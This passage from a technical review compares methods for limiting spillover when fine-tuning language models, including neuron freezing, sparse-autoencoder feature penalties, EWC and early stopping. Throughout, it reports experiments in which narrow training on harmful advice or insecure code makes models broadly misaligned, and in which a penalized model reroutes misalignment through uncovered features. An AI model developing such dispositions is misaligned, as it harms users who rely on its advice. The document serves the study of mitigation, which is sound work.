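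Freezing a neuron's weights also doesn't hold its activation constant, because training can change the layers that supply its inputs. An earlier layer might learn to activate a frozen right-leaning neuron more strongly, which would push many answers to the right. With InhibitFT, training can still cause a general shift through these neurons, though less directly, and this may be one reason that more than half of the spillover remained on average.

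### Late neurons and late layers

The two freezing experiments seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues reduced spillover by freezing neurons that were mostly in the later layers, while Mukherjee and colleagues reduced it by freezing all but the last layers. If the late layers contain most of the neurons responsible for a general political leaning, training only those layers should be a bad way to limit spillover.

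The difference could be due to the trait, since the depth experiment covered unsafe advice and sycophancy and showed no benefit for sycophancy. A political leaning might depend on different layers from either.

The method used to locate neurons could also be responsible. Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations differed between two models, but such a difference can originate in a much earlier layer. If training changes layer 5, every later layer receives altered input, so the largest differences may build up near the end of the model. Activations also often grow larger in later layers, which would raise raw scores there. Activation differences therefore don't show where training made the important changes. Similarly, in the steering experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, the layers that most easily produced unsafe answers weren't those whose training spread such answers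 most.

Both methods may work, and they may work better together. The late layers could contain both topic-specific and general neurons, and training those layers with the general neurons frozen would then mainly change the model's opinions on the trained topic. A single experiment on IdeoINST could test this by training four versions of each model: one with ordinary training, one with only the late layers trained, one with the general neurons frozen, and one with both restrictions. Each version would need several learning rates so that the researchers could compare spillover at the same shift on the trained topic.

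### Penalizing selected features

Freezing a neuron is crude because one neuron may have several functions and a political leaning may be spread over many neurons. The selective penalty by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, which did better than a KL penalty on the training data in an earlier comparison, acts on features instead of neurons. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of more than 60,000. Each entry is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the activations.

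They applied this to harmful advice rather than politics. Starting with a Llama-3.1-8B model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad financial advice, they chose the features in three stages:

1. They compared the misaligned model with the original on 44 general prompts and kept the features at layer 20 whose average activation had changed most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether its answers improved.
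3. They adjusted the strength for each remaining feature, allowed at most about 10% incoherent answers, and picked the 20 features with the strongest effects.

They then trained the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a feature that had become stronger in the misaligned model, the penalty at each token of the training answer is

max(0, z − z_ref)²,

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z_ref is its activation in the reference model. A feature that had become weaker has the same penalty with the sign reversed. The penalty is zero as long as a feature stays at its original level or moves in the harmless direction, and the thousands of other features can change freely.

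After ordinary training on financial advice, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. LDIFS, which penalized changes in activations without selecting features, had not produced a comparable reduction in tests by Kaczér and colleagues.

Penalizing random features, or those whose activations had changed most, gave little or no protection compared with the full procedure. InhibitFT chooses neurons only by their change in activation, which is close to the first stage of this procedure. InhibitFT might therefore work better if it tested smaller groups of political neurons by patching and froze only those that move a model's stance on several topics.

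Penalizing the 20 features from the financial model also reduced misalignment by up to 95% on average for six other kinds of harmful data, such as bad health advice and insecure code. If this held for politics, a developer could identify general features by training on two or three issues and use them to protect many other issues. But the harmful datasets all lead to a similar kind of bad character, whereas Tam's steering experiments suggest that partisanship has more than one dimension.

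Freezing layers helped here too. A penalty at layer 20 can't influence the weights in the layers above it, so those layers may learn to produce misaligned answers anyway. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, the strong penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% and hardly increased incoherence. Freezing those layers without the penalty barely reduced misalignment, from 40% to 38%. This agrees with the depth experiment, in which training the early layers was enough to spread unsafe advice.

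### Misalignment by another route

All the results above come from one pass through the data. Over further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations: the features might have changed their meaning during training, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misalignment in ways the penalty didn't cover, or the earlier layers might have started using features other than the 20 chosen ones.

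The features seemed unlikely to have changed meaning, because the sparse autoencoder still described the model's activations well after long training. Freezing the layers after layer 20 didn't prevent the misalignment from returning, so those layers weren't necessary for it. The researchers also let the misaligned model write answers while replacing its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model, one token at a time. The misalignment disappeared, with no increase in refusals or incoherent answers. The misalignment signal must therefore have been present by layer 20, presumably in features that the penalty didn't cover.

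Searching the retrained model for harmful features revealed a new set at the same layer. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the old and new features together, misalignment stayed lower through long training. This suggests a practical routine of training, searching for new harmful features and adding them to the penalty, though the list may never be complete.

A political model could get around a penalty in the same way, perhaps more easily. If the penalty blocked a general right-leaning feature, a model trained to oppose taxes might rely instead on an attitude toward government regulation, like the parameter h in the earlier example. Its new answers about gun control could then seem to follow from its view on taxes, so the spillover would be harder to spot than a sudden willingness to give dangerous advice. A developer would need to measure stances on many issues throughout training, for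 at least as long as the final model will train.

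## Penalizing movement of the weights

A penalty on movement lets every weight change, but adds more to the loss the further a weight gets from its value in the reference model. Freezing, by contrast, holds some weights still and lets the rest change freely. The penalty depends only on the weights, so the training program doesn't have to compare the two models' answers.

### Distance from the starting point

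The simplest version, L2-SP, treats every weight alike:

L(θ) = cross-entropy + (λ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i,ref)².

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i,ref is its value in the reference model, and the sum runs over all the weights. Weight decay, which had little effect on the probit line, pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their reference values.

In the two-parameter model, a penalty of weight 1 gives

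L = ½(1 − g − t)² + ½(g² + t²),

which is smallest at g = t = ⅓. The intended shift is 0.67 and the spillover is 0.33. Ordinary training passes through exactly this point on its way to g = t = 0.5, so the penalty has only weakened the training.

This conclusion still holds if the general leaning g moves faster than the issue-specific adjustment t. Suppose g moves seven times as fast because seven times as many weights contribute to it. Each weight then needs to move less, so the penalty for a given change in g is a seventh of the penalty for the same change in t. Spillover is seven-eighths of the intended shift with or without the penalty.

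A moderate penalty can leave ordinary task learning intact. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weights moved less as the penalty grew, while accuracy stayed within the margin of error up to a penalty strength of 10. Fine-tuning may therefore move weights further than a task requires, but the two-parameter model gives no reason to expect that this extra movement is the spillover.

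### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty, in proportion to its importance F_i for the behavior to be kept:

L(θ) = cross-entropy + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,ref)².

Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017 to stop neural networks from losing old skills while learning new ones. Van de Ven (2025) notes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the method is loosely based on a neuroscience theory that the brain protects the synapses it needs for earlier skills.

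The importance F_i is the weight's Fisher information. A program calculates it before fine-tuning begins:

1. It gives the reference model a prompt x from the behavior to be kept and samples an answer y.
2. It calculates how quickly log p(y | x) changes when weight i changes slightly.
3. It squares that rate and averages the result over many answers and prompts.

A weight that barely affects these answers has an importance near zero and can move almost freely.

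EWC is closely related to a KL penalty on the same prompts. The KL divergence from the reference model is zero at the start of training and can never be negative, so it has no slope there and grows at first with the square of the change. For small changes,

KL(reference, model) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij Δ_i Δ_j,

where Δ_i is the change in weight i and F_ij is an entry in the full Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, those with i = j, and ignores the terms for pairs of different weights.

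If importance is measured on questions about policing and abortion, EWC is a rough substitute for using those questions as anchor prompts. Once the program has the importance values, it can train the model without the prompts. However, it needs extra memory to store the original weights and an importance value for each one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, put the memory overhead at three times the size of the original model.

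### Which opinions to measure importance on

In the two-parameter model, the stance on other issues is g. Importance measured on those issues is 1 for g and 0 for t, so the penalty is ½g², the same as with anchor prompts. On the trained issue, where the stance is g + t, both parameters have importance 1. The table shows where training ends for different mixes of questions, with λ = 1.

| Questions used to measure importance | Importance of g | Importance of t | Intended shift | Spillover |
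|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other issues only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% other issues, 10% trained issue | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Half and half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Trained issue only | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

EWC confines the change in stance entirely to the trained issue when the questions used to measure importance leave that issue out. Including the issue weakens the intended shift, and using only questions about it gives the same result as the plain distance penalty. A general political questionnaire is therefore a poor choice for measuring importance when a developer wants to change a model's stance on taxation, although the harm would be small if only one question in ten concerned taxes.

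Questions about closely related issues could have the same effect. Answers about public spending probably depend on some of the same weights as answers about taxation, so protecting the answers about spending would partly protect those about taxation.

### What the two parameters leave out

A real network does not have one weight for a general leaning and another for taxation. If the same weights help determine answers about taxation and policing, protecting the model's views on policing also slows learning of the new stance on taxation. Zhang and colleagues listed the neurons linked to each of six political topics, and most of the neurons on any one list were on all six, which suggests that the topics share many weights.

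Evidence from harmful traits is more encouraging. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified weights linked to one kind of narrowly harmful training data and pruned them before fine-tuning. The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior but showed less emergent misalignment. Pruning weights found with one kind of harmful data often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind. So at least some of the weights behind the broader misalignment were not essential for learning the narrow behavior.

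Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix causes a separate problem, because the penalty then ignores whether changes to different weights add up or cancel. Suppose the stance on policing is the sum of 1,000 weights and training raises each by 0.001. The stance changes by 1, and the full quadratic penalty is ½. EWC instead adds up 1,000 penalties of ½ × 0.001², which total 0.0005, a thousand times too small. If half the weights rose by 0.001 and half fell by 0.001, the stance wouldn't change, but the EWC penalty would still be 0.0005.

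A shift in general political leaning could easily be a small, coordinated change in a very large number of weights, which is the kind of change that EWC underestimates most. A larger λ would compensate, but it would also penalize harmless changes that cancel each other out. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes replacing the diagonal with a rank-1 matrix, which penalizes coordinated movement in one direction. The paper's method is for diffusion models, which are used mostly to generate images. If a single direction accounted for most of a language model's partisanship, a similar approximation might suit political opinions better than the diagonal.

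EWC also measures importance only at the starting weights, so it can underestimate the importance of weights that hold a firm opinion. If a single weight sets the log-odds of "yes" on a yes-or-no question, and the model says "yes" with probability p, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Moving p from 99% to 50% gives a true KL divergence of 0.64, but EWC's estimate is 0.10. An equally large change in the weight moves p from 50% to 1%, where the true value is 1.61 and EWC's estimate is 2.64.

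EWC may therefore give too little protection to the opinions a model expresses with the most certainty. This could matter in practice, because Terry's reference model gave most of its political ratings with near certainty. Adding questions that the model answers with less certainty might help, as long as those answers depend on the same weights.

### Five ways to calculate importance

Researchers who use EWC often don't describe how they compute the Fisher information, and their code does it in different ways. Van de Ven compares five methods. The exact method considers every possible answer to every example, weighted by its probability. To reduce computation, the second method does the same for only 500 examples. The third samples one answer per example from the model. The "empirical" method uses the dataset's correct answer instead, and the batched method adds up the gradients for a batch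 of correct answers before squaring the sum.

The tests used small image classifiers that learned five tasks in sequence. On handwritten digits, every method reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 85% without EWC, but the best λ differed between methods by orders of magnitude. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

| Method | Final accuracy | Training time |
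|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled answer | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

All five methods did far better than training without EWC. Using 500 examples for the exact calculation was nearly as accurate as using the full dataset and took much less time, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples before resorting to approximations.

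For political opinions, the exact method is practical on forced-choice questions with a few options. Free text has too many possible answers, so a developer would have to sample some from the reference model. The empirical method is a poor fit because a question about abortion has no correct answer. If someone supplied "no" for a question that the model answers "yes" 99% of the time, the weight in the earlier example would get an importance of 0.98 instead of about 0.01. A value of λ that works with one method may be useless with another.

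### What EWC has preserved in language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all the weights of a two-billion-parameter Google model on Lithuanian web text to teach it the language, and used EWC to try to preserve its existing knowledge. They measured the weights' importance with the empirical method on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

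With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks. Its Lithuanian scores also improved on five of the seven, so the penalty still allowed it to learn from the new training. Without EWC, the model's benchmark scores fell, including its score on grade-school mathematics, which the Lithuanian text hardly covered. The model kept its mathematical ability only at penalty strengths above about a million. At the highest strength, 10¹², its scores were close to the original model's, which suggests that it had barely changed.

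The protection extended beyond the MMLU questions used to measure importance, since six of the seven benchmarks were other tests. However, Šliogeris and colleagues didn't compare EWC with a plain distance penalty or a lower learning rate, either of which might have preserved the same skills. Knowledge of English and mathematics may also be easier to separate from Lithuanian than an opinion about policing is from one about taxes.

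Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) apply a similar penalty to safety behavior in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. It uses the full Fisher matrix to find the most sensitive directions, then penalizes the part of a low-rank adapter's update that lies along them more heavily. Further terms stabilize the rest of the update and discourage overlap between the two parts.

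To measure the loss of safety behavior, they assembled 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts and checked which ones the model refused. They report that safety behavior deteriorated up to 50% less than with ordinary fine-tuning, with comparable performance on the new tasks. The 50% figure is the best case, and it reflects the whole method rather than the Fisher penalty alone.

Their formula also calculates the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task. They then check that movement along the sensitive directions reduces refusals, but the initial measurement resembles the "trained issue only" row in the earlier table. For taxation, a penalty based on this measurement could restrict the weights that the new stance needs. Measuring sensitivity on the other issues would avoid this.

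*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also adapts EWC to preserve safety training during fine-tuning on both harmless and deliberately poisoned data. None of these experiments measured political stances, and no published test of EWC seems to have done so.

### Importance inside a low-rank adapter

Combining EWC with a low-rank adapter saves memory during training, but the obvious method of calculating a separate importance for each number in the adapter's matrices A and B gives misleading values for A. The adapter changes a weight matrix by the product BA. B is zero at the start of training, so changing A alone has no effect on the model's answers. Every number in A therefore has an importance of exactly zero, whatever the prompts, although A will affect the answers as soon as B changes.

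Zheng and colleagues instead measure importance for each entry of the full weight matrix and penalize changes in the product BA. They tested this on an image classifier that learned a series of tasks from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. They measured stability, which is how well the model retained old tasks, and plasticity, which is how well it learned new ones.

| Importance measured on | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
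|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain adapter) | 83.0% | 87.6 | 98.9 | 0 GB |
| The original model, once | 83.9% | 93.2 | 94.7 | 1 GB |
| A and B separately | 86.4% | 94.2 | 96.5 | 4 GB |
| The full matrix, updated after each task | 87.9% | 94.5 | 98.0 | 6 GB |

The full-matrix method kept nearly all the protection and lost less than one point of plasticity. Measuring importance once on the original model worked much less well, but the comparison may understate how well it would work for a developer who wants to change a single political stance. A fixed measurement can't protect tasks that the classifier learns later, but a developer training a model on taxation alone wants to preserve only what the original model already does.

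### Do smaller updates spread less?

Drake and Eberstadt tested a plain distance penalty in their experiments on emergent misalignment. Full fine-tuning on insecure code had made Qwen2.5-32B write insecure code without making it broadly misaligned. Perhaps full fine-tuning could change the weights enough to learn the narrow task separately. If so, forcing the changes to be smaller might make the model broadly misaligned.

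| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

General misalignment stayed very low at every strength. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the size of the update doesn't explain why the behavior stayed narrow. The evidence for this is thin, because at the two highest strengths the model wrote no insecure code and had nothing to generalize. Each row also comes from a single run, and the highest misalignment rate is only nine answers out of 800.

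The experiment also cannot show whether a distance penalty would confine a trait that does spread, since there was almost no spread to begin with. Even at its weakest setting, the penalty had a serious drawback: it removed about nine-tenths of the trained behavior.

In the same work, full fine-tuning changed the model's activations about 1.75 times as much as a rank-1 adapter did, but the adapter caused far more general misalignment. A limit on the total change in activations would therefore have favored the adapter. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues found that distances between weights predicted forgetting poorly in their toy problem, even when scaled by importance.

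### Early stopping

Stopping training early also limits how far the weights can move, because each step changes them only slightly. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping on models trained to write insecure code, saving checkpoints throughout each run of about 40 steps. For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code.

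The 93% average comes from seven runs, in which the models had learned 75% to 100% of the task by that point. A lower learning rate had a similar effect on GPT-4o, whose checkpoints outside developers cannot access. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

These results can be consistent with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that longer training mostly moves a model along its probit line. Misalignment rises with the trained behavior along a fixed line, but if the line has a low intercept, misalignment can stay rare until late in training, even when the model has learned 93% of the task. The next table compares two made-up lines, one for a test domain close to the training data and one for a distant domain.

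| Rate in the trained domain | Close domain (α = −0.3, β = 0.6) | Distant domain (α = −3.5, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 92% | 71% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 86% | 12% |

Suppose training ends with a trained-domain rate of 99%. When that rate has reached 92%, or 93% of its final value, only 1.8% of the model's answers in the distant domain are misaligned, which a small test could easily miss. The last 7 points of learning raise the distant-domain rate to 12%, so misalignment seems to appear suddenly even though the model never leaves the line.

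This explanation works only if the trained behavior ends up close to 100%. If it leveled off at 60%, the distant rate would stay below 0.1% throughout. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model. By step 8, the model had learned 100% of the measured skill and was still aligned, but it ended the run 4.4 points less aligned on a 10-point scale than its secure-code counterpart. A fixed line can't give two levels of misalignment for the same trained-domain rate. Either the skill test had reached its ceiling while the underlying tendency kept growing, or the model stopped following the line.

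The medical results fit the close-domain pattern better. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on general questions about harm and safety. The misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the learning on average, and no model could avoid it while keeping at least 90% of its task performance. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained on medical advice, and their other domains were close to it, so the two sets of results agree where the training domains overlap most.

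Early stopping can therefore be very useful without confining a trait by the equal-shift standard. It picks an earlier point on the unconstrained curve, which gives up little of the intended shift when most of the spillover comes near the end. Early stopping probably helps less with political stances, because even a small shift is visible near the middle of the scale. If spillover and the intended shift grow together throughout training, stopping halfway leaves about half of each.

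Graham and colleagues don't report economics scores for their shorter Gemma-3 runs, so we can't tell from those runs whether this happens. Scoring checkpoints from an ordinary run on economics and the other subjects would answer the question for one model. It would also give the unconstrained curve needed to judge EWC or any other penalty.
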